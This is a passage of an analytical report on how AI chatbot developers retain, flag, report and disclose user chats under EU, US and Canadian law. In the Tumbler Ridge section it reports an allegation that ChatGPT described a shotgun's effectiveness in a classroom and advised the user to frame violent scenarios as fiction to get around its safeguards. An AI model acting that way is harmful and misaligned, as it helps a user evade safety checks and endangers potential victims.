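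The exemption expired on 3 April. In July, legislators replaced it with the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which applies until 3 April 2028. The regulation excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. France accepted the exclusion to avoid delaying the law, but called the exclusion's wording "very broad" in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

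A company that uses the new exemption may store messages only after it has identified suspected abuse. It may keep them to report the case, block the account, create a digital fingerprint of confirmed material, let the user challenge the decision, or answer a lawful request from the authorities. It must delete them as soon as it no longer needs them for one of these purposes, and after 12 months at the latest. If a scan finds nothing suspicious, the company must delete the data immediately.

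The US period is a minimum and the European one is a maximum, so the two conflict slightly. Suppose a US messaging company identifies an image from a user in Lyon on 1 March and reports it to NCMEC on 3 March. Section 2258A requires the company to keep the image until 3 March the next year, while the European exemption requires the company to delete it by 1 March, two days earlier. The EU regulation allows for duties to preserve data under EU or national law, but that probably does not include US law.

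A chatbot developer probably falls outside the ePrivacy Directive, in which case it never needed the exemption and lost nothing when the exemption lapsed. The US reporting duty is not a legal obligation under the GDPR, so for users in the EU the developer would rely on legitimate interest, and it has its own good reason to keep illegal images off its servers. After *Meta Platforms*, the year of storage that follows the report is harder to justify because it mainly serves the police.

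The exemption's expiry in April matters to developers who want to keep broader logs. Hardly anyone disputes that stopping child abuse is a serious enough purpose, but without the exemption, that purpose alone did not entitle companies to scan private messages. They needed a specific law, and legislators gave it an end date and strict limits on storage.

### Why this category is easier to justify

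Possessing a photograph of a child being abused is illegal, regardless of who has it or what they intend to do with it, whereas a question about poisons might come from a nurse or a novelist. A company could therefore be breaking the law by keeping such an image, so Congress had to protect providers from liability when they report and preserve it. Companies don't need comparable protection to store a prompt about malware.

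Companies can also find known images without anyone looking at users' other pictures. They compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each upload and compare it with a list of hashes of confirmed abuse images. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 providers had access to it.

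This method is much less useful for AI-generated images. A newly generated picture is not on any list, so the developer needs a classifier that estimates what the picture shows. Classifiers find new victims that hashes would miss, but they also flag some innocent pictures. The new EU regulation therefore requires a person to confirm previously unidentified material and suspected grooming before the company reports either. Section 2258A has no such requirement, although OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends human review before every report.

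### A father's photographs for a doctor

Human review does not always prevent a false accusation. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the father took them on his phone, which copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days after he took the pictures, Google disabled the account, and he lost his email, contacts, years of family photos and his phone number. The New York Times reported his story in August 2022, identifying him only as Mark.

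Google had also reported Mark. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his Google data, including his searches, location history, messages and photos. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not tell him because his phone number and email no longer worked. Mark sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore his account. A Google manager told the newspaper that the company's reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the pictures.

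A police officer eventually cleared him by examining the evidence and closing the case. Google's decision was harder to reverse, because section 2258A gives a reported user no right to an explanation or an appeal. The EU regulation would have helped him more had it applied, because it requires companies to offer a complaints procedure and to tell blocked users how to complain to a regulator or go to court.

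One case does not show how often this happens. The EU regulation requires companies to publish error rates and complaint outcomes, which should eventually give a better idea.

### Pressure to widen the category

Congress has already widened the reporting duty once, through the REPORT Act, which added child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child to commit a sexual offence. In 2025 NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of enticement, 158% more than the year before, and trafficking reports rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes much of the increase to the new duty and believes the figures now give a more realistic view of how many children traffickers exploit online.

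That is a good argument for the change, but enticement is harder to recognise than an abuse image because it takes place in conversation. A reviewer may need to read much of the chat to tell a predator from an uncle arranging to collect his niece. OpenAI advises companies to include enough of the chat to make its meaning clear and to avoid collecting more. The wider duty still does not require anyone to search or store chats in advance, so a developer can comply with it and still offer zero retention for text.

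OpenAI also wants US states to punish people who deliberately try to generate child-abuse material with prompts, even when the model refuses, and to protect companies that preserve evidence in good faith. A person who tries 40 wordings to get such an image is plainly worth investigating. But if prompts become the evidence, developers will have a stronger reason to keep them, and the exception to zero retention could expand from images to text.

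Other proposals would extend mandatory reporting beyond child abuse. The Cooper Davis Act, a bill that a US Senate committee approved in 2023 but Congress did not pass that session, would have required providers to report certain drug offences to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Congress can name an agency to receive such reports and set a period for preserving them, as it did for child-abuse material, but messages about drugs would still be harder to judge. A buyer, a worried parent and a journalist might all ask a chatbot what fentanyl pills cost and how people hide them, and a developer that faced a fine for missing the buyer would be tempted to report all three.

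## Consumer chatbots: what is kept after the user says no

A US statute requires developers to report child-abuse images and preserve what they reported. For most other misuse, no statute sets a retention period, so the developer decides how long to keep a consumer's chats. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let consumers opt out of training, delete chats or use a temporary mode, but all three still keep some of those chats for safety reasons.

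After a user says no, providers ordinarily keep chats for three to 30 days, but they keep them much longer if an automated system has flagged them or a person has reviewed them. Even a good classifier can flag many more innocent chats than abusive ones, so many innocent chats may be kept for the longer periods.

### What the three companies keep

OpenAI still keeps the chats of a user who refuses to let it train on them. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes it from view immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Temporary chats never appear in the history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days "for safety purposes".

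If OpenAI bans content or an account, it may keep the data for longer to protect its services from fraud and abuse. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) sets no end date for this and lists only the factors the company considers, such as the purpose, the sensitivity of the data and the harm a leak could do. Article 13 of the GDPR lets a controller give criteria when it cannot give a retention period, so this list may formally comply, but a banned user can't tell from it when OpenAI will delete her chats.

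Google uses the same setting, "Keep Activity", to control chat history and the use of chats to improve its AI models. If a user turns it off, Google does not save her future chats in her history or use them to improve its models, unless she sends feedback. Google still keeps these chats, and temporary chats, with the account for 72 hours, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). It uses chats from the last 24 hours as context for its answers, and keeps the rest partly in case a system fails. If the setting is on, Google deletes chats after 18 months by default.

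Human reviewers may read a chat for safety reasons even when the setting is off. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. It is unclear whether a temporary chat reviewed for safety is deleted after 72 hours or kept for up to three years, though Google's general statement about reviewed chats suggests the latter.

The Anthropic row in this table comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company's schedule for consumers.

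| Developer | Ordinary period | Flagged or reviewed chats | Classification scores | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days after deletion | Up to 2 years if flagged | Up to 7 years if flagged | None for the lengths |
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days after deletion, or for a temporary chat | No fixed limit for banned content or accounts | No separate period | Safety; protection from fraud and abuse |
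| Google | 72 hours for temporary chats or with Keep Activity off | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them | No separate period | Answering the user; protecting Google, users and the public |

Google keeps temporary chats for three days, which makes it harder for OpenAI to show that it needs to keep its own for up to 30. The comparison does not settle the matter, because Google also keeps some data for longer to prevent fraud and abuse, and does not say for how long. An attack that unfolds over two weeks would also be hard to reconstruct from three days of chats.

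### Anthropic's two years and seven years

Anthropic has published the most precise schedule of the three. When a user deletes a chat with Claude, Anthropic removes it from her history immediately and from its back-end storage within 30 days. If she has allowed training, Anthropic may keep her chats in de-identified form in its training pipelines for up to five years. It keeps feedback and the data submitted with it for five years. The 30-day rule that Anthropic (2026) introduced in June for its most capable models did not affect consumer plans.

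If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating its Usage Policy, the company keeps the prompts and answers for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same periods for flagged chats in business accounts. In both cases, an automated flag is enough to trigger the longer retention, even if no employee has confirmed a violation.

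Anthropic may also keep chats for longer than two years. "In all cases", it may keep them as the law requires, to resolve disputes, or "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy". The last exception has no time limit and serves the same purpose as the two-year period.

Anthropic gives no reason on its schedule for choosing two years or seven. An older version, from about mid-2024, had the same two periods and listed only general criteria, any of which could justify almost any period: the nature of the data, how long someone uses the service, and the company's legitimate interests and legal obligations.

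Anthropic has changed other parts of the schedule since then. It used to delete ordinary consumer chats within 90 days and keep feedback for ten years. It also kept classification scores for seven years for all its products, whether or not it had flagged the chat, so the present rule on scores is narrower. When it introduced five-year retention for training data, it did give a reason, telling users in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that the longer period would better support model development and safety improvements.

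There are plausible reasons to keep some flagged chats for two years. A group that sells phishing kits may return under new names after eight months, and an investigator could recognise it from its old prompts. A banned user may also sue. But these reasons apply to confirmed and fairly serious cases. They do not justify the same maximum for someone planning an attack on a water plant and someone who asked for an obscene poem about a colleague.

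Anthropic presumably keeps scores longer than transcripts because they reveal less, but the seven-year period is harder to defend than that reason suggests. If the company deletes the text after two years and the score after seven, it holds an accusation for five years that neither it nor the user can check. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, but the user would have no evidence left to show that the score was wrong.

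A developer that wants to recognize repeat offenders over a long period could keep a reviewer's short written finding, much as banks must record how they assessed an alert. A score alone from an old classifier is a poor substitute, particularly if the company has since replaced that classifier for making too many mistakes.

### An invented example: 100 million chats

The numbers in this example are invented. Neither Anthropic's schedule nor OpenAI's European policy gives an error rate for the systems that flag chats, so outsiders can't do the calculation with real figures.

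Suppose a developer handles 100 million chats a month and 1 in 10,000 is abusive. That makes 10,000 abusive chats and 99,990,000 others. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusive chats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- true flags: 90% of 10,000 = 9,000;
- false flags: 0.1% of 99,990,000 = 99,990;
- share of flagged chats that are abusive: 9,000 ÷ 108,990, or about 8%.

The flagged chats include about eleven innocent ones for every abusive one. The classifier correctly clears 99.9% of innocent chats, but there are so many of them that the 0.1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the abusive chats it finds. It also misses 1,000 abusive chats.

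The result depends heavily on how common abuse is and how strictly the developer sets its threshold:

| Assumption | True flags | False flags | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| Abuse is ten times as common | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| Abuse is ten times as rare | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 8,000 | 9,999 | 44% |

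The rarest kinds of abuse are often the worst. The base rate for biological weapons misuse is probably far below 1 in 10,000, so nearly everyone a classifier flagged for it could be innocent. The stricter threshold in the last row removes nine in ten false flags but misses another 1,000 abusive chats a month. That trade-off may be acceptable for catching spam but not for catching people who want to make a nerve agent.

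If the developer keeps every flagged chat for two years without checking it, and each month looks the same, the log will eventually hold about 2.6 million chats, of which 2.4 million are innocent. If the developer keeps the scores for seven years, it will hold about 8.4 million mistaken scores.

If people review every flag and delete the false ones within 30 days, the developer never holds much more than one month's false flags, about 100,000 chats. With perfect reviewers, its two-year log would contain 216,000 confirmed cases of abuse and no mistakes. Real reviewers make mistakes, and if they judge 95% of abusive and innocent chats correctly, each month's reviews leave 8,550 abusive chats and about 5,000 innocent ones in the log. About 63% of what the developer keeps is then abusive, compared with 8% before review.

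At three minutes a chat, reviewing 108,990 chats takes about 5,450 hours a month. If one person can read for 120 hours a month, the developer needs about 45 reviewers. A company with 100 million chats a month could probably pay for that, or have a second, slower classifier discard the obvious errors first.

Human review also intrudes on privacy. Employees would read nearly 100,000 innocent chats a month, and some users would rather have their chat stored unread for two years than have a stranger read it tomorrow. Reviewers don't need the account name to decide whether a chat breaks the rules, so the developer can hide the name until reviewers confirm a violation. The developer can also let unreviewed flags expire after 30 days, since a shortage of reviewers doesn't justify keeping them any more than N26's excuse justified its blacklist.

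A chat cleared in the first week can look different later, when the same account asks for the missing piece of an attack. The developer can address much of this problem by keeping a cleared chat until day 30 and extending the period only if the account triggers another flag. Some slow attacks would still go undetected. The developer would have to show how many, and how serious they were, before keeping all falsely flagged chats for two years.

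When a reviewer finds that a flag was wrong, they should delete the classifier's score along with the text of the chat, or replace the score with a note that the flag was wrong. Suppose a pharmacist asks which common painkillers are deadliest in an overdose, and the classifier flags the chat as a request for help with poisoning. A reviewer clears the chat and deletes the text on day 20, but the score stays for seven years. The pharmacist is then worse off in one respect than before the review, because the evidence that would clear her is gone. If the developer has already banned her because of the flag, however, it should keep the chat until any dispute ends.

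### When flagged chats train safety models

Anthropic can still train on some of a consumer's chats after she opts out. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that "Even if you opt out, we will use Materials for model training" when the company has flagged them for safety review. Anthropic says it does this to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies and "advance our safety research".

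ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared Anthropic's privacy policy of 8 July 2026 with the January version. Both contain the exception. Anthropic separates a flagged chat from the user's ID, then uses it to train its internal "classification and generative models" for trust and safety. Classification models label chats. A safety team might use a generative model, which writes text, to invent attacks for testing a classifier.

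Anthropic reserves the right to link the chat to the user again if it needs to enforce its rules. The chat is therefore still personal data under the GDPR, and the user keeps her right to object even after her user ID is removed. The text itself may also identify her, for instance if she pasted in her CV.

The exception has widened. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train on flagged chats to better detect violations and enforce its policy, including by training models for its trust and safety team. That version did not list research as an aim. At that time, Anthropic otherwise trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in or reported the material themselves. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change to the present system, in which users who don't want their chats used for training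 have to turn it off.

The July 2026 policy also broadened which flagged chats fall under the exception. The January version covered chats flagged for potentially violating Anthropic's Usage Policy, and the July version adds chats flagged for "harmful content" and for potential violations of its policies in general. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the changes, assures users that they can control whether their conversations improve its AI models, but it mentions neither this change nor the exception itself.

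Anthropic's help pages mention this use of flagged chats, but more narrowly than the terms do. *Is my data used for model training?* refers to "training models for use by our Safeguards team", and the *Claude data privacy FAQ* refers to improving internal trust and safety models. A person reading these pages would expect her flagged chat to help train a better filter, but not necessarily to be used in a research project.

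The difference matters because training a filter is closer to the purpose of detecting misuse than safety research is. A developer that trains its classifier on confirmed phishing chats is still trying to detect phishing. The factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR mostly favour this use, because the link to the original purpose is direct and a classifier that outputs only a score is unlikely to repeat anything the user wrote. Offenders also change their methods, so a filter that never learned from recent cases would get worse. A regulator would probably treat such training as part of misuse detection, or at least as compatible with it.

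"Safety research" can mean much more than finding abusive accounts. A developer might study how lonely people talk to chatbots, or train its public model to refuse dangerous requests more politely. Both could be worthwhile, but neither finds an abusive account, and the second improves the product that the user declined to help improve. Such research is a new purpose, so the developer would need to apply the legitimate-interest test to it separately, and the user's refusal would weigh heavily against it. Anthropic's help pages suggest that the company uses flagged chats mainly for internal safety models, but its terms would allow the wider use.

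Anthropic might answer that the GDPR gives scientific research more leeway. Under Article 5(1)(b), reusing data for research counts as compatible with the original purpose if the controller applies suitable safeguards. According to ConductAtlas, the July policy added "Scientific Research" alongside legitimate interest in its table of legal bases, for both research and model training. But research is not one of the GDPR's six legal bases, so the balancing test still applies. The label could still disadvantage users, because Article 17(3)(d) lets a controller refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research. A company that called all its safety training research could try to use this exception, which was meant for projects such as cancer registries, to keep innocent people's chats.

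OpenAI, by contrast, says in its European policy that it uses content to improve its models' "general capabilities and safety" if the user has training enabled or gives feedback. A ChatGPT user who has refused training therefore has a stronger reason to expect that her chats won't be used to train safety behaviour either. OpenAI still monitors those chats for misuse, and it does not expressly rule out using them to improve its detection systems.

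Google takes steps to protect people from harm even when Keep Activity is off, and gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example. It also promises not to use temporary chats to train its AI models. A safety classifier is an AI model in the ordinary sense, so Google should explain whether the promise covers safety classifiers.

The false-flag calculation suggests a fairer rule than any of these, which is to train on flagged chats from users who opted out only when the abuse is confirmed. A developer has a good argument for overriding the user's choice in those cases, because otherwise abusers could keep their methods out of the training data by changing a setting. That argument doesn't cover innocent chats flagged by mistake, which make up 92% of the flagged chats in the invented example.

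Harmless chats that were flagged by mistake are valuable because they help train the classifier not to flag similar ones. But the developer can get such examples from users who have left training on. When Anthropic asked users to share their chats in 2025, it told them that this would make its systems "less likely to flag harmless conversations". If volunteers can supply harmless chats, it's difficult to show that the developer also needs them from people who refused. There may be exceptions, for example if nurses or security researchers refuse so often that the training data contains few examples of how they write. The developer could then ask some of them for permission.

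Timing also matters because training is hard to undo. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* explains that turning off training does not remove a user's data from training runs that have already started or from models already trained. A false flag creates the same problem. If the developer trains on flagged chats each night and reviewers clear the pharmacist's chat on day 20, deleting the chat won't remove whatever the model has learned from it. The developer should therefore review a flagged chat before training on it, at least if the user has refused training.

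### The Italian fine against OpenAI

Europe's best-known case on a chatbot developer's legal basis for processing personal data concerned training, and a court annulled the decision without ruling on the legal basis. The Italian privacy regulator's decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), arose from press reports about a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Ten days after the fault, the regulator temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April 2023 on condition that OpenAI take several measures, including a public information campaign.

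In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had not shown it had identified a legal basis for using personal data to train its models before it started doing so. It also objected to the company's privacy notice, its lack of age checks, and its failure to report the March 2023 breach to the regulator or carry out the first campaign as ordered.

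The finding on legal basis would also have helped in judging misuse logs, although the case was not about how long OpenAI kept flagged chats. The same objection could be made to a developer that logs every chat and writes its legitimate-interest assessment only after a complaint.

OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it on 18 March 2026 because the Italian regulator no longer had the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead on cross-border processing. The Italian regulator opened its penalty proceedings in January 2024 but did not decide them until November. In between, on 15 February, the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

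The regulator argued that it could still punish infringements completed before February 2024, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court disagreed and held, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion, that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator as long as nobody has adopted a final decision. It added that a regulator's power to act should not depend on whether an infringement was completed or continuing, because a court would otherwise have to examine the merits before it knew whether the right authority had brought the case.

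The court did not reach OpenAI's other arguments, including those on legal basis. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga also noted that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. OpenAI therefore can't cite the judgment as approval of its practices, although the findings against it were annulled and critics can't rely on them as law.

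Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. Developers and users therefore have little direct guidance on the companies' retention periods. No surviving decision establishes whether two years is too long for an unconfirmed flag.

Such a decision is most likely to come from Ireland. Google provides Gemini in the European Economic Area through an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland is the controller for users there, and Anthropic lists an Irish company in its privacy policy. Regulators in other countries can still take urgent temporary measures and handle cases that substantially affect people only in their own country. But a complaint from a user in Milan who wants Anthropic to delete a wrongly flagged chat will probably go to Dublin, as the French users' complaints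 about Vinted went to Lithuania.

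## Police and court access to OpenAI's logs

When a developer keeps chats for its own safety work, others may have a legal right to demand them. OpenAI has faced conflicting pressures in two disputes over ChatGPT. After a mass shooting in Canada, ministers and victims' families blamed the company for not telling the police about a user it had banned. In a copyright suit in New York, a judge ordered it to keep chats that users had deleted, despite its objection that this violated their privacy.

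### An account banned but not reported

Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 and then killed herself. Six of the victims were under 14, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the attack injured another 27 people.

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O’Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers. They banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police, because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

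CIPPIC describes the flagged chats as scenarios involving gun violence. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to act. The Standard's summary adds that some of them thought the chats pointed to real violence.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and told the RCMP about that too.

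In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones published an account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), ChatGPT allegedly vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. The magazine did not describe its sources. If the account is accurate, the model's answers were a separate failure that no rule on storage or reporting would have corrected.

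### Longer retention or a lower threshold

Longer retention would not have changed the decision in June 2025, because the reviewers already had the flagged chats. In the letter, O'Leary does not blame a deleted chat, a training opt-out or an expired log. Older conversations might have revealed a plan, but OpenAI has not said that any were missing.

It is also unclear whether more transcripts would have exposed the second account, since a company recognises a returning user mainly by a phone number, payment card or device.

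OpenAI has since made its criteria for reporting users to the police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria. A referral in June would have given the police a name about eight months before the shooting. It is unknown whether they could have prevented it, since they would still have needed grounds to act, and writing violent fiction is not a crime.

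The best argument for retention in this case is that OpenAI could have reread the accounts it had banned under its old criteria and found this one, if its new criteria were already in force before 10 February. In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". Rereading accounts in this way requires a company to keep the chats behind its most serious bans for long enough to review them again. OpenAI's policy already allows this, since it sets no fixed limit for banned content. The argument does not extend to users whom nobody has flagged.

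A lower threshold also has a cost, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose reviewers confirm violent content in 5,000 accounts a year, and ten of these belong to people who will attack someone:

| Rule | Accounts referred to the police | Future attackers among them | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 3 | 97 |
| Looser | 2,000 | 8 | 1,992 |

The looser rule identifies five more attackers, but it also sends the police reports on 1,895 more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Many people would accept that trade to prevent five shootings. But the police would have to investigate 20 times as many reports, and Germany's experience with money-laundering reports suggests that they might not examine each one closely. A visit from armed officers can also harm someone innocent, such as a teenager who was writing a horror story.

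### What Canada has done since

Four ministers met with OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. The company then promised direct contacts for Canadian police, further work on its referral criteria, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that the government was threatening a new law, while experts urged caution. The family of 12-year-old Maya Gebala, who was shot in the head and neck, sued OpenAI, according to Global News. Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police.

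Canada's privacy commissioners have had to deal with OpenAI collecting too much data and disclosing too little. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told Global News that Canadians need protection from imminent harm, with "appropriate thresholds" and protection for privacy. In May 2026 he and three provincial regulators finished a joint investigation of ChatGPT, unrelated to the shooting, and found that OpenAI had broken privacy law, among other things by making it hard for people to access, correct and delete their data. Bronskill and Karadeglija (2026) reported in *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* that Dufresne treated any duty to disclose threats as a separate issue.

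British Columbia's commissioner is investigating the shooting itself and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. On 27 October 2026, the commissioner's office (OIPC BC) announced that OpenAI was challenging the order.

The main legislative response is Bill C-34. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt themselves or others. It would also have to direct the user to immediately available support and provide human interaction. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about a risk of death or serious harm.

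The bill does not seem to create a general duty to report. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times opinion piece against the bill, cites section 58(1), which would require a company to disclose in its safety plan any criteria and processes it has for escalating chats to the RCMP. The piece warns that users will censor themselves and that police could end up reviewing their chats. Both worries are reasonable, but the section would at least let outsiders see a threshold that OpenAI applied privately in 2025. According to the government's summary, the bill would not require services to proactively monitor all harmful content. The summary mentions no duty to store chats.

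Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill in June but thought it fell short of what the province wanted.

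Parliament has not passed the bill. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, had cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee. Debate in committee has mostly been about an age limit for social media and the definition of hate speech, so the rules on police referrals may get less scrutiny than they deserve.

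### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI models, and other news organisations later joined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because these might contain answers that reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked instead whether it could set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do this without an order. On 13 May 2025, she ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law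 required it (Wang, 2025).

MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that the preservation order was meant to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some users probably do delete chats for that reason, but others delete them because they concern private matters such as a divorce, and OpenAI had to keep those chats too.

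OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains which customers the order affected:

| Customer | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted chats? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| Developers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), without zero data retention | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API customers with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI had stored nothing |

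The court clarified on 27 May that its preservation order was not meant to cover Enterprise customers, but a judge could have decided otherwise. Zero-retention customers had firmer protection, since a court cannot order OpenAI to keep a chat that no longer exists.

OpenAI's usual 30-day storage was enough to bring everyone else's chats under the order. A user who chose a temporary chat in June 2025 could reasonably expect it to be deleted within 30 days, but the order required OpenAI to keep it indefinitely. OpenAI stored the data separately, and only a small legal and security team could access it.

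OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved on 9 October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed websites, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were.

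OpenAI may still have copies of chats that American users deleted in the summer of 2025. In October 2025 the company described the data it had kept as "limited historical" data from April to September and promised to resist handing it over.

### Twenty million chats as evidence

The publishers also wanted to read chats that users had not deleted. Lee (2026), a lawyer at Jones Walker, recounts that OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations. It then wanted to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works. In the autumn of 2025, Wang issued another order in the same case, requiring OpenAI to produce the whole sample of "retained, anonymized" logs.

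OpenAI objected that the court was approving one of the largest transfers of private personal information in its history. According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations (200 to 1,200 out of 20 million) might support their claim that ChatGPT recites articles word for word. These percentages are OpenAI's best argument, but they concern only one of the publishers' claims, and a sample can also be evidence of how rarely something happens.

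On 5 January 2026 Judge Stein affirmed the production orders. He rejected both the privacy objection and the proposed search (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). He found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, given the safeguards (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)). OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and 20 million is a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs it keeps in the ordinary course of business (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). But a person who told ChatGPT about her employer, town and illness may still be recognisable without her name.

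None of these users had sued anyone, and most had presumably never asked ChatGPT for a newspaper article. OpenAI kept their chats to provide a chat history and run its service, but they became evidence in a copyright case. Purpose limitation would restrict OpenAI from reusing a log for a new purpose, but it does not stop a US judge from demanding the log. A misuse-monitoring log would be no safer from such a demand, and it might interest an opposing lawyer more because it contains the company's own notes on what went wrong.

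Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, as arguing that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data in the first place. His criticism is fair for any copy that users have tried to delete, though a little unfair in general, since users want their chat history.

Deleting data also carries legal risk. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)). The allegations include deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The motion may lead other companies to keep everything. A company can protect itself better by setting a short deletion schedule before any dispute begins and pausing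 it only for data that a particular case requires. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide claims in the copyright case without a trial.

### How often governments ask

Police requests are still few, but they are growing quickly. OpenAI distinguishes between non-content requests, such as a subpoena for a user's name and payment details, and content requests, such as a search warrant for prompts, answers and files. It reports 13 content requests in the second half of 2024, 75 in the second half of 2025, and 146 in the first half of 2026.

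| Requests received | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

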